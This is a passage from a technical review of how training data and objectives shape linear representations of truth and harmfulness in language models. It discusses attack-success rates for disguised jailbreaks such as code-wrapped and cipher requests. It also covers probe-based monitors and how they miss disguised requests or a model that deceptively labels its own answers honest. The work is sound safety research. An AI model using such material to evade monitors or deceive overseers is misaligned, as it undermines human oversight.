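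| Type of example | Share | Loss if the model ignores truth | Loss if it knows the truth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both statements true | 80% | 0.22 | 0 |
| Both statements random | 20% | 6.15 | 4.61 |
| Average | | 1.41 | 0.92 |

Knowing the truth value saves 0.49 nats. In practice the model has to infer it from whether the first attribute matches the one it has memorised, and a random attribute is correct 1% of the time, which reduces the saving to 0.47. As the number of possible attributes grows, the saving from knowing the truth value approaches

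$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho),$$

which is 0.50 nats for $\rho = 0.8$. It is largest, at 0.69, when half of the examples are true, and only 0.056 when 99% are.

The saving also depends heavily on how well the two truth values match. If the second statement copies the first's truth value half the time, and otherwise gets a fresh one with the same 80% chance of being true, the saving with many possible attributes falls from 0.50 to 0.11 nats. If the two truth values were independent, the saving would be zero.

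There is little evidence that real text clusters in this way. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event was certain to have happened. The annotators marked about 2.1% of the events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked false in 0.090% of cases, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. But the annotations record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that peace talks did not resume contains a "false" event. The figures are therefore weak evidence of whether falsehoods cluster. The effect is also small. Knowing whether one event is marked false would reduce the loss in predicting the same label for another by about 0.0002 nats, although a model could combine evidence from the roughly 24 labelled events in an average article.

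### From memorised facts to a truth direction

The simplest model in the paper is a one-layer transformer in which each position sums transformed versions of the tokens so far. Training makes the token "France" add to the output entry for Paris and subtract from the input entry for France. The token "Paris" does the opposite, so the contributions cancel after "France Paris". After "France Rome", nothing cancels, which leaves the input entries for France (negative) and Italy (positive) and the output entries for Paris (positive) and Rome (negative).

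A linear probe can't yet detect the mismatch, for the same reason it can't solve XOR. Each activation is the sum of a part for the subject and a part for the attribute, so the activations for France–Paris and Italy–Rome add up to the same vector as those for France–Rome and Italy–Paris.

Layer normalisation then divides each activation by its length. Suppose that every activation has a 1 in the entries for its current token and its position, and that each leftover is $+1$ or $-1$. A true statement has no leftovers, so its activation has length $\sqrt2$, while a false one has four and length $\sqrt6$. After the division, the position entry is 0.71 for true statements and 0.41 for false ones, so a threshold of 0.56 on that entry separates them. The division also leaves the scores for the next attribute larger after a true statement, so the model predicts the memorised answer more confidently,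 which lowers its loss.

The team then trained all the parameters of a one-layer transformer on data with 512 subjects and 512 attributes, where 99% of the examples were true. The model learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches it had memorised the facts, and it predicted the memorised attribute with near certainty even after a false statement. Truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and the change was sudden. At about the same time, the model became less confident after false statements.

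A larger share of true examples delayed the second phase, as expected from the smaller benefit. The truth direction still appeared when 99.9% of examples were true. When all of them were true, it appeared only in the simpler model, whose attention is fixed, because a model that can adjust its attention learns to ignore the first statement. This suggests that a developer who filtered out every falsehood might also remove what leads the model to represent truth.

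In this language, "true" means only that an attribute usually follows its subject in the training data, so a misconception that most documents repeat would count as true. A monitor that relied on a direction encoding this kind of truth would reproduce such errors.

The same two phases appeared in small transformers trained on English sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts. The team made false versions by swapping in another answer of the same kind, such as a different language that a person speaks, and paired sentences that were both true or both false. By the end of training, true and false sentences were almost perfectly separable in the last hidden layer. But each model was trained on only one type of fact, so the experiment doesn't show that a direction learned from facts about languages would work for facts about birthplaces. The team also didn't compare these models with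 ones trained on mixed pairs, which would have been the most direct test of whether the matching truth values caused the result.

### Checks in pretrained models

Earlier falsehoods affect ordinary language models in the predicted way. When Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama-3-8B complete a statement about which language someone speaks, the correct answer was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Linear probes separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. At layer 11, adding the direction from the average false activation to the average true one tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences. This suggests that the model uses the direction, but it doesn't show how the direction arose.

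To see how a linear encoding of truth develops, the team tested checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from different points in its pretraining. Each prompt contained four statements, and the first three were either all true or all false. The probe classified those three as true or false, and the model completed the fourth. "Extra uncertainty" is how much more spread out the model's predictions were after false statements than after true ones, measured by entropy.

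| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra uncertainty | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 84% | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The model again learned many facts before truth became clearly readable, but the phases overlapped and there was no sudden jump. The team suggests that this is because a real model is trained on new facts throughout training. In Pythia, the truth direction emerges gradually over many layers, and the team found no sign that layer normalisation creates it. The one-layer model therefore shows one way a truth direction can arise, but it may well arise in other ways in large models.

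If a truth direction helps a model predict the rest of a document, it may represent what is true according to that document. This would fit the results of Lampinen and colleagues, whose truth probe flipped during conversations about chakras and consciousness. It would also make the direction a poor guide to deception, because a model can represent a claim as false while writing text that presents it as true. The paper's experiments did not test deception.

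In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) give more general evidence that prediction shapes concept directions. They studied 12 linguistic concepts, such as part of speech and types of name, at 19 checkpoints of two smaller Pythia models. At each checkpoint they fitted a probe and measured how sensitive the next-token loss was to changes along the directions the probe used. They compared these directions' share of the total sensitivity with the share expected from the same number of random directions, and scored the concept by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. In an activation with 2,048 entries, 16 random directions would account for about 0.8% of the total, so a concept whose 16 directions account for 3.1%, four times as much, scores 2. They then subtracted the score for a probe fitted on control labels like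 those of Hewitt and Liang.

The first clear peak in this measure came before the steepest rise in probe performance for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 of the 12 in Pythia-1B. We would expect this order if concepts become readable because they help prediction, but Wang and colleagues only observed training without changing it. They also didn't test any safety concepts.

### How often a fact has to appear

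A concept may need to appear many times in the pretraining data before a model represents it linearly, even if the concept is useful for prediction. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied this for 24 factual relations, such as the capital of a country or the instrument a musician plays. The study used models with public training data, OLMo (1 and 7 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion).

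They didn't use a yes/no probe. Instead, they asked whether one linear formula could turn the activation for any subject in a relation into the activation from which the model predicts the answer. If $s$ is the activation at "Miles Davis" in a middle layer and $o$ is the final activation before "trumpet", the formula is

$$o \approx Ws + b.$$

To find $W$, they measured how small changes in $s$ affect $o$ for eight examples of the relation and averaged the results. They then rescaled $W$ for each relation, because the average tends to underestimate the size of the effect.

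The team mainly tested the formula by using it to edit activations, for example to make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. The causality score is the share of these edits that worked. The team preferred this score to checking whether the formula predicts the same word as the model, because an early checkpoint that gives the same answer to everything would easily pass that check.

The team counted how often each subject and answer had appeared together by searching Dolma, OLMo's training data of roughly 2 trillion tokens, for more than 10,000 names and terms. They counted a co-occurrence whenever both terms were in the same training sequence. They also reconstructed the training batches in their original order, so they could tell how often a pair had appeared in OLMo's training by each of eight checkpoints. They lacked the batches for GPT-J, so they counted documents in its training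 dataset, the Pile, that contained both terms.

In OLMo-7B, a relation's causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often its subject-object pairs appeared together on average, and 0.66 with how often its subjects appeared. Scores were consistently above 0.9 once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's pretraining data, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B's. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish this.

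Training stage mattered much less than the count. Relations that had passed the threshold by the first checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens, were usually already close to linear. A pair that appears once every 41 million tokens reaches 1,000 co-occurrences by then, while one that appears once every 2 billion tokens reaches that count only at the end of training. This could help explain why *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025), another study of checkpoints, found that linear separation and effective steering emerged late for some concepts. The models may not have seen enough examples of those concepts earlier in training, although that study did not count them.

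A model can also know a fact without representing the relation linearly. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the causality score for that relation was only 0.44. The stars and their constellations had appeared together only 21 times on average in the pretraining data. Good answers about a rare topic therefore don't guarantee that a linear method can find the underlying information.

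The association was strong enough that the team could estimate how often the answers occurred in a model's training data from how linear the relations were. When they fitted this method on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, 65% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the actual frequency, compared with 42% when they used only the model's probabilities for the answers.

Merullo and colleagues state that they can't draw causal conclusions, because pretraining models with different frequencies would have been too expensive. Common facts also differ from rare ones in other ways. They may appear in clearer sentences or involve simpler relations. For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit, the correlation was only 0.42, perhaps because counting pairs of words is a poor measure of how often such knowledge is mentioned. The thresholds also can't be converted into a number of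 harmful documents, since harmfulness isn't a link between two names.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often a safety concept appeared in the pretraining data. They pretrained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus different amounts of posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for offensive content. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the data, and the team trained two models at each percentage.

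They then fitted linear probes on the output of every attention head to detect toxic statements in ToxiGen. Average accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) with 25% forum text than with none, and more heads reached high accuracy. The improvement is small, and the interval may understate the uncertainty if it treats heads within the same model as independent. The models with forum text were also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion. A control with the same amount of extra harmless text would have shown how much of the gain came from the toxicity.

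The effect on steering was much larger. The next table shows the toxicity (from 0 to 100) of text the models produced from ToxiGen prompts, and their prediction loss on ordinary web text. Steering shifts the activations of 30 heads away from toxicity.

| Training data and steering | Toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered text, no steering | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Filtered text, weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 |
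| 10% forum text, no steering | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% forum text, weak steering | 16.3 | 2.65 |

The added text made the unsteered model more toxic but much easier to steer. With more than 10% forum text, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered model trained on filtered text alone. Li and colleagues explain the benefit by arguing that a model has to store more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts compete for space. In a tiny transformer trained on artificial sequences, they measured the largest absolute cosine similarity between a rare feature's direction and that of any other feature. This similarity fell sharply as the rare feature became more common. The result offers a reason why a rare concept might be hard to read or change on its own, though it doesn't establish that the same thing happened with toxicity in OLMo.

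The mix of examples may matter as well as their number. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), small models learned to copy either the first or the last item of a sequence. A linear probe could clearly identify which task a model was doing only if its pretraining curriculum had been imbalanced between the two. Balanced data therefore do not always make concepts easier to read with a probe, although the theory of supervised labels usually assumes balanced data.

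### What a developer could change

The work on truth suggests keeping reliable and unreliable text in separate documents, so that one statement helps a model predict whether the next will be true. Developers often pack several short documents into one training sequence, and they could avoid packing a fact-checked article with a conspiracy theory. So far, support for this idea comes from toy models and small transformers trained on pairs of statements that were always both true or both false. But if all the reliable documents are encyclopedia articles and all the unreliable ones are forum posts, the model can reduce its loss just as much by tracking style, and a truth probe may detect formal writing instead. To avoid this, a developer would need reliable and unreliable text in similar styles.

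Raising a concept's frequency has better support, because Li and colleagues tested it by pretraining models on different data. However, they tested one concept in a small model, and probe accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. The link between frequency and linearity is much stronger for facts, but it is a correlation. Adding harmful text can also teach a model to produce it, as happened with the unsteered models, so a developer would have to rely on later training or steering to undo this.

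Adding more examples of a concept may do little if the concept doesn't help predict the text that follows. A developer could choose documents in which harmfulness changes the later text, such as forum threads where moderators respond to abuse, or write explicit safety labels into the training text. In the experiments with artificial data, the truth direction appeared when truth helped predict the second statement. When every example was true, the direction still appeared in the simplest model, whose attention was fixed, but not in models that could adjust their attention. These experiments changed the training data directly, but they tested only factual truth in small models. It is still a conjecture that harmfulness and deception also get a readable direction when they help predict later text.

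## Training data that makes the model name the concept

If developers write safety labels into the training text, the model has to predict them like any other token, and this alone makes the label linear at one point in the model. Suppose a model reads a request and must then write "unsafe" or "safe". As with "king" and "queen" earlier, the log-odds depend on the last-layer activation $h$ and the difference between the two words' output weights $u$:

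$$\ln\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})} = (u_{\text{unsafe}}-u_{\text{safe}})\cdot h.$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe, and with a threshold of zero it reproduces the model's choice between the two words. So if a model labels 95% of requests correctly, a linear probe on its last-layer activation can do the same. For example, if the output weights are $(2,1)$ for "unsafe" and $(1,-1)$ for "safe", the probe's weights are $(1,2)$. An activation of $(1,0.5)$ then gives log-odds of 2, or an 88% chance of "unsafe" rather than "safe". Normalising the activation just before this step changes the size of the log-odds but not their sign.

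*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a probe on layer 28 of Qwen3-1.7B that separates cases where the model declines to answer a question from cases where it answers wrongly. The ten tokens that score highest along the probe's direction are all versions of "as", and "there" comes next. The model's refusals most often open with these two words. The probe picks up how the model is about to begin its reply, which need not involve any general representation of the model's knowledge.

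This argument covers only the last layer, at the position just before the verdict. A network can solve the XOR problem in its hidden layers and then produce its answer with a weighted sum, so a model can give perfect verdicts even if no linear probe can read the concept in its early layers. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) finds that concepts form gradually over a range of layers. The concept may also be unreadable to a linear probe at the words of the request, where the model computes activations before it starts its reply.

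At the position where linearity is certain, a probe adds little to reading the model's verdict. An operator could use it to set a stricter threshold, for example by flagging every request where "unsafe" has more than a 5% chance against "safe" (log-odds above $-2.9$). But if a disguised request leaves the model confident in "safe", the probe will also miss it. The problem is worse for deception, because when a model has to label its own answers and falsely writes "honest", the log-odds also favour "honest".

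Ordinary refusal training already teaches a model to open with either a refusal or an answer, so the same argument applies to most chat models. Training a model to name the concept would help a monitor mainly if it also changed the middle layers or the activations at the request. Specific labels may be able to shape directions. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes earlier work that fine-tuned models with refusal tokens for different categories and then found separable directions for those categories.

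### Concept Concentration

The most developed attempt to apply this kind of training to harmfulness is Concept Concentration (COCA). Yang and colleagues (a different team from Yang, Saxe and Latham) introduced it in May 2025 in the paper on representation intervention mentioned earlier. A revised version of the paper appeared at ICML 2026 as *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*. The team argues that harmfulness is often nonlinear in a model's activations, and that making the model name harmful concepts before it answers pushes those concepts into a linear subspace.

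COCA changes only the training responses. GPT-4o receives a request and its original response, and rewrites the response in a fixed format with these parts:

1. Reason about the request.
2. List the concepts it involves.
3. Check whether any of them are unsafe.
4. Decide to refuse if they are, or to help if they aren't.
5. Give the original response.

When someone asks for a card game for a children's birthday party, the listed concepts are card games, birthday parties and kids. The check finds nothing unsafe, and the response recommends Uno. When someone asks how to evade the police, the concepts include evading law enforcement, and the response is a refusal. GPT-4o got different instructions for the two kinds of request. For helpful ones, it was instructed to explain why the request was safe, so it didn't have to determine the label itself.

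The training set had 10,000 illegal instructions and 60,000 helpful ones. The team fine-tuned four pretrained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mostly with two methods that edit activations and leave the original weights unchanged. LoFiT adds learned vectors to the outputs of attention heads, and ReFT learns a correction to activations within a small subspace. For comparison, the team also trained the same models on the original responses.

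The tests used 1,071 harmful prompts in six categories of attack that the training data didn't contain. Some prompts hid the request in role-play, code or a cipher. Others gave the model the start of a harmful answer to complete, and others came from an automated search for effective wording or from real conversations. Another model judged whether each response was unsafe. The table uses results from the first version of the paper and gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the six categories, for models trained with LoFiT. "Reasoning supervision" is an earlier method that, like COCA, trains the model to reason about safety before answering, but it doesn't use COCA's list of concepts.

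| Model | Original responses | Reasoning supervision | COCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.9% | 17.1% | 10.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.0% | 18.6% | 16.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.2% | – | 19.2% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 32.5% | – | 11.7% |

With ReFT, COCA lowered the average for LLaMA from 44.3% to 22.4%. The gains don't depend on a stronger model writing the data. When LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the new responses instead of GPT-4o, the average was 13.2%. But the trained models remained vulnerable to some attacks, such as requests hidden in code, which succeeded 36% of the time against LLaMA and 62% against Gemma.

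The models became safer without refusing everything. Qwen's refusal rate on 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones fell from 32.8% to 21.2%. LLaMA's average score on five mathematics and coding benchmarks was 44.3% with COCA and 43.6% without. COCA raised its score by about two points on one set of school maths problems and lowered it by about two on one coding test.

### Is erasing a nonlinear concept always destructive?

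The COCA paper motivates the method with a theorem about erasure. Let $X$ be an activation and $Z$ a concept, such as harmfulness, that is statistically dependent on it. An erasure is a function $r$ for which $r(X)$ is independent of $Z$. The paper measures the damage from an erasure by the average squared change in the activation, $J(r) = \mathbb{E}\lVert r(X)-X\rVert^2$, or a weighted version of it. According to the theorem, no erasure does less damage than replacing every activation with the overall average, which removes all information about the request.

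A two-dimensional example refutes this. Let $Z$ be $+1$ for harmful requests and $-1$ for harmless ones, and let $U$ be $+1$ for English and $-1$ for French. Suppose all four combinations are equally common and the activation is $(Z,U)$. Setting the first entry to zero gives $(0,U)$, which is independent of harmfulness but keeps the language. The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 when every activation is replaced with the average, $(0,0)$.

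The error is in one step of the proof. If $\mu$ is the average activation, expanding the square gives

$$J(r) = \mathbb{E}\lVert r(X)-\mu\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert X-\mu\rVert^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(X)-\mu)\cdot(X-\mu)\big].$$

The proof sets the last term to zero because it treats $r(X)$ as constant once $Z$ is known, but independence doesn't imply that it is. Among harmful requests, $(0,U)$ still varies with the language. In the example, the three terms are 1, 2 and $-2$, which add up to 1, whereas setting the last to zero would give 3.

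The concept in this example is linear, but a nonlinear concept also works. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent entries, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $Z = x_1x_2$, which is the XOR problem. Each entry alone is independent of $Z$, so deleting $x_2$ erases the concept and preserves $x_1$. The damage is again 1, compared with 2 for the constant.

The abstract of the ICML version still calls erasure without loss "infeasible" in the general nonlinear setting, and the project page of Yang and colleagues states the theorem in its original form. The lay summary published with the abstract says only that it is difficult to erase unsafe behaviour without making the model less useful.

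That weaker claim is reasonable. *LEACE* only conjectures that it is infeasible to block every nonlinear reader without damage unless one knows in detail how the data arise. This conjecture is about finding a good erasure, which may be very hard even if one exists. The linear results that *COCA* uses as a contrast also meet a lower standard. They guarantee only zero covariance, which *COCA* treats as independence, although the XOR square has zero covariance without independence.

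*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still called nonlinear erasure largely an open problem, and restricted its method to linear projections because more flexible functions might damage other information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves that erasure can be exact under ideal conditions. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an activation and then rebuilds it. If the compressed version is independent of the concept and the activation is rebuilt perfectly, no reader can recover the concept from it and the other information survives. The vector $(Z,U)$ meets these conditions, since $U$ is independent of $Z$ and the activation can be rebuilt from the two together.

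*MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) takes a more practical approach. It repeatedly adjusts activations against a classifier for the concept while keeping them close to naturally occurring ones. Across 119 combinations of data, model and concept, its best variant outperformed earlier nonlinear methods. Training a model to represent harmfulness linearly could still make erasure easier and require less compute, but the theorem doesn't establish that such training is necessary for erasure.

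### What the concentration result proves

The team's other theoretical result concerns why naming concepts should make them linear. The model in the proof has a learned map that turns the activation into a new vector $\tilde h$. A concept head, which is a linear probe trained along with the map, predicts harmfulness $Z$ from $\tilde h$. A reply head predicts whether to refuse, using $\tilde h$ and the concept head's output. The loss adds a penalty of strength $\gamma$ on the squared weights of both heads. The corollary states that wherever the loss has zero slope,

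$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde h, Z) = (\alpha+\gamma)\,w_c,$$

where $w_c$ holds the concept head's weights and $\alpha$ is a positive number. The team concludes that training concentrates the information about harmfulness along $w_c$.

For a yes/no label, however, the covariance is always a single vector, even in an untrained model. The corollary adds only that this vector lines up with the head's weights, and its proof is approximate. The proof replaces the head's S-shaped output function with a straight line, assumes activations vary about equally in all directions, and omits the reply head's effect on $w_c$.

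A more basic flaw is that the loss in the corollary penalises the heads' weights but not the size of $\tilde h$. Doubling $\tilde h$ and halving both heads' weights leaves every prediction unchanged and cuts the penalty to a quarter. As long as the map can be rescaled like this, the slope of the loss can be zero only if both heads have zero weights, which makes the covariance zero too. Adding a penalty on the size of $\tilde h$ would fix this without changing the formula.

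Even after that repair, the formula would not constrain nonlinear information. Suppose $\tilde h$ has the entries $(a, u, uZ)$, where $a$ matches $Z$ for 90% of requests and $u$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The covariance with $Z$ is $(0.8, 0, 0)$, and the best linear head uses only the first entry, so all the covariance lies along the head's weights. If a developer erases that entry, no linear probe can find the concept, but multiplying the other two entries recovers it perfectly. Such entries might remain because the rest of the model's answer depends on them.

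The models that the team trained have no separate concept head. The team suggests that a language model's own layers can do the same job when the model writes out the concepts. The case for linearity then rests again on the argument about output tokens, which guarantees linearity only at the end of the network. The word to predict also varies from request to request, so the argument supports a direction for each word but not a single direction for harmfulness.

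### Evidence from activations

The direct evidence that the geometry changed is a set of two-dimensional plots. The team recorded LLaMA's activations for prompts at layer 16, halfway through the network, and plotted them along the two directions with the most variance. After COCA, helpful and harmful prompts separated clearly, and disguised harmful requests lay closer to undisguised ones. In the other plots, the team saw a nonlinear boundary between helpful prompts and attacks.

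A line that separates the groups in such a plot is also a linear probe in the full space, so the plotted prompts are linearly separable after COCA. But overlap in the plot from before COCA doesn't rule out that they were already separable, as with the earlier plots of true and false statements. Suppose that harmful and harmless requests differ by 1 along one direction, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class, while topic and length each vary with a standard deviation of 5 along two other directions. A linear probe separates the classes almost perfectly, but the plot shows only topic and length because they have the most variance. If training increases the difference from 1 to 20, harmfulness becomes the direction with the most variance and the plot shows two groups, although the probe was already accurate.

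The plots may therefore show that COCA strengthened a linear signal, which would still help a developer with few labels. The team could have tested this by fitting new probes at layer 16 of both models, using only plain requests, and comparing their accuracy on disguised requests. The first version of the paper reports no probe accuracy.

The team's other evidence is that interventions work better after COCA. This evidence is less direct than it sounds, because LoFiT and ReFT train the model on the new responses rather than locating a harmfulness direction and deleting it. LoFiT also adds the same vectors to the activations for harmful and harmless requests, so the addition itself can't move them apart. Any change in their relative positions has to come from how later computations process the shifted activations.

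Erasing a direction from a COCA-trained model would have been a better test of whether COCA makes harmfulness easier to isolate. The experiments applied ACE, a linear editing method, only to LLaMA without COCA. Attacks then succeeded only 9.3% of the time, but the model's average on mathematics and coding fell to 7.3%. If COCA had made harmfulness easier to isolate, the same edit should have done less damage to a COCA-trained model. The experiments also combined COCA with representation rerouting, which trains the model to scramble its activations on harmful requests. COCA made little difference there, with average attack success for LLaMA at 7.8% without it and 7.0% with it. Rerouting also often breaks the output, and 39% of responses to one set of 2,000 harmful prompts were malformed.

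A successful edit would not prove that the concept lies along the edited direction, either. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT into the features found by sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many components. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. Sparse autoencoders have flaws and may lack a feature for some concepts, but the result is a reason to measure representations separately from behaviour.

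### Could reasoning explain the gain?

A COCA-trained model writes several sentences about a request before it answers. This could make it safer even if its activations for the request didn't change. Once the model has written that a piece of code asks for help with drug trafficking, its context names the crime explicitly. The reasoning may just turn a disguised request into a plain one, which the model could already refuse. When LLaMA was trained on the original responses, only 2.5% of direct illegal instructions succeeded.

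The comparison with reasoning supervision supports this explanation. Reasoning supervision achieved about 80% of COCA's reduction in average attack success for LLaMA and more than 90% for Qwen. The table shows the LLaMA results by category.

| Attack category | Original responses | Reasoning supervision | COCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search | 71.8% | 34.4% | 17.1% |
| Role-play | 47.0% | 3.5% | 5.5% |
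| Cipher | 20.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Completion | 24.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Code | 77.0% | 54.0% | 36.0% |
| Real conversations | 29.3% | 7.8% | 2.1% |

COCA's remaining advantage comes mostly from the automated-search and code categories. Automated search had only 64 prompts, so its gap is 11 prompts. Code had 200 prompts, and its 18-point gap is harder to attribute to chance. Naming concepts could help with code because the model has to state what the hidden request is about. This explanation also requires no change in geometry.

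The team also tested whether the specific concepts matter. In one variant of the training data, every unsafe request had the same generic concept, such as a violation of ethical guidelines. In another, the reasoning was generic. Attack success rose in every category, by 3.5 to 36 points, with the largest increases for automated search and role-play. The average rise over both variants was about 17 points. That would put LLaMA at around 27%, compared with 17.1% for ordinary reasoning supervision.

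The team takes this as evidence that explicit concept reasoning is necessary. The result is also hard to reconcile with the geometric explanation. If COCA worked by giving harmfulness one consistent direction, using the same label for every harmful request should work well, because the model would learn to predict the same words each time. Varied labels should pull the model towards several directions. The same-label variants did worse, which is what we'd expect if the benefit comes from working out what a request asks for.

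The named concepts aren't always right, either. In one of the paper's sample outputs, the model describes a question about making illegal drugs as one about smuggling them. In another, it describes a question about intimidating someone by text as a ransom demand. It refuses both, so identifying them as broadly criminal was enough, but a monitor that used the names to sort requests by type of harm would have misclassified them.

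Making a COCA-trained model answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning, would help show whether its resistance to disguised requests depends on that reasoning. If the model still resisted, training must have changed how it processes those requests. The first version of the paper reports no such test, and none of its experiments involve deception by the model.

### Safety tags in pretraining text

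Labels can also go into the pretraining text, where they could shape the model's representations from the start. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text that classifiers had scored for harm. The team inserted a special tag only in passages that the classifiers flagged as unsafe, at random positions making up 5% of the length.

A model that recognises unsafe text can lower its loss by giving the tag a probability of about 5% throughout such passages and almost none elsewhere. The tag therefore supervises harmfulness at many positions, whereas a verdict after the request supervises it at only one. However, the first tag appears after about 20 tokens on average, and from then on the model can predict further tags from the presence of an earlier one, without judging the content. The training signal for judging the content itself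 therefore comes mostly from the opening of each passage.

Maini and colleagues use the tag in a search method that runs as the model writes. At each step, the method computes how likely the tag is to follow each candidate continuation, then discards the half of the candidates most likely to be followed by it. This amounts to monitoring the model through its output weights, much as the probe for "unsafe" and "safe" does.

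After safety training and further fine-tuning on harmless maths problems, harmful requests succeeded about 8% of the time on models pretrained with the tag and about 30% of the time on models given it only in fine-tuning. The gap may partly reflect other changes to the data, because the first group was also trained on harmful pages rewritten as educational text, examples of refusals and moral lessons, while the second had standard pretraining. With these changes but no tag, the rate was 20.0%, which suggests that the tag and its search method account for about 12 points of the gap.

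Maini and colleagues say the main goal of the tags is to make the model represent safe and unsafe content separately. Their evidence is that attacks succeed less often, but this could be because the search method filters the output. They didn't report whether a newly trained probe detects harmfulness better in the tagged models than in the comparison models. Testing this would be straightforward, since the comparison models already exist.

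### Source and quality labels

The closest measurements of internal representations come from models trained with labels unrelated to safety. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on educational web pages with labels for each page's address, topic or quality. Depending on the model, the label came either before the page, where the model wasn't trained to predict it, or after the page, where the model was trained to predict it from the text.

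The team then fitted probes for a document's topic, quality and author, and read the activation at the 100th token, or at the last token of shorter documents. At an intermediate layer, the model pretrained without labels had the lowest accuracy on all three tasks. Some models trained with labels at the end of documents did better, even though the probes read most long documents well before the label. Supervising one late token can evidently change middle layers and earlier positions, which doesn't necessarily follow from the argument about output weights. But because the probes were small nonlinear networks, the experiment shows only that the information became easier to recover, not whether it became linearly readable.

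The labels didn't hurt the models' general ability. With detailed topic labels at the end, a model needed 20% less training text to match the ordinary model's benchmark performance. However, when the team replaced a three-level quality label at the end with a two-digit score, probes for quality did as well or slightly better, but probes for topic did worse. Fan and colleagues think the model over-specialised in predicting the score. A developer who adds a fine-grained harmfulness score might therefore make other concepts, perhaps including other safety concepts, harder to read.

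Labels at the start of a text can also make concepts harder to probe. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages with known rules, some with labels describing which rules each text followed. When the prompt was short, classifiers recovered the rules less accurately from the activations of models trained with labels than from those of models trained without them. With longer prompts, the models trained with labels could infer the rules. A likely reason is that a model given the rules in advance during training gets less practice at inferring them from the first few words. Fan and colleagues saw gains from labels in either position, but they tested real web pages and usually gave the model 100 tokens to read.

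Many chatbot requests are shorter than that. For harmfulness, putting the label after the text seems safer because the model then always has to infer it, but nobody has compared the two positions on harmful text.

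## Training the model with a probe attached

A label in the training text affects the hidden layers only through the words the model has to predict. A developer can influence a hidden layer more directly by attaching a small classifier to it and adding a term to the training loss that depends on the classifier's output. Training then changes the activations that the classifier reads. Developers use this set-up for two purposes, which need different losses.

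### Keeping a concept readable or keeping its score low

Let $h$ be an activation and let $p = \sigma(a\cdot h+b)$ be the classifier's estimate that a text is toxic. A developer may want toxicity to stay easy to read, whether or not a given text is toxic. Each text then needs a label $y$, which is 1 for toxic text and 0 for harmless text, and the model and the classifier train together on

$$\mathcal L_{\text{readable}} = \mathcal L_{\text{LM}} + w\,\big[-y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)\big].$$

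Here $\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary language-modelling loss and $w$ sets how much the classifier's errors count. A classifier that trains along with the model in this way is called an auxiliary head.

Alternatively, the developer may want the model to be less toxic, and may use the score of an existing probe as a penalty of strength $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{low}} = \mathcal L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,p.$$

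Suppose a toxic text scores 0.88 and a harmless one 0.12. Before weighting, the head's loss averages 0.13 and the penalty averages 0.50. If training lowers both scores to 0.02, the penalty falls to 0.02, but the head's loss rises to about 2.0. The head's loss is low only when toxic and harmless texts score differently, so it directly rewards a readable distinction. The penalty falls when any text's score falls, so it doesn't reward a difference between the two.

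### How RECAP works

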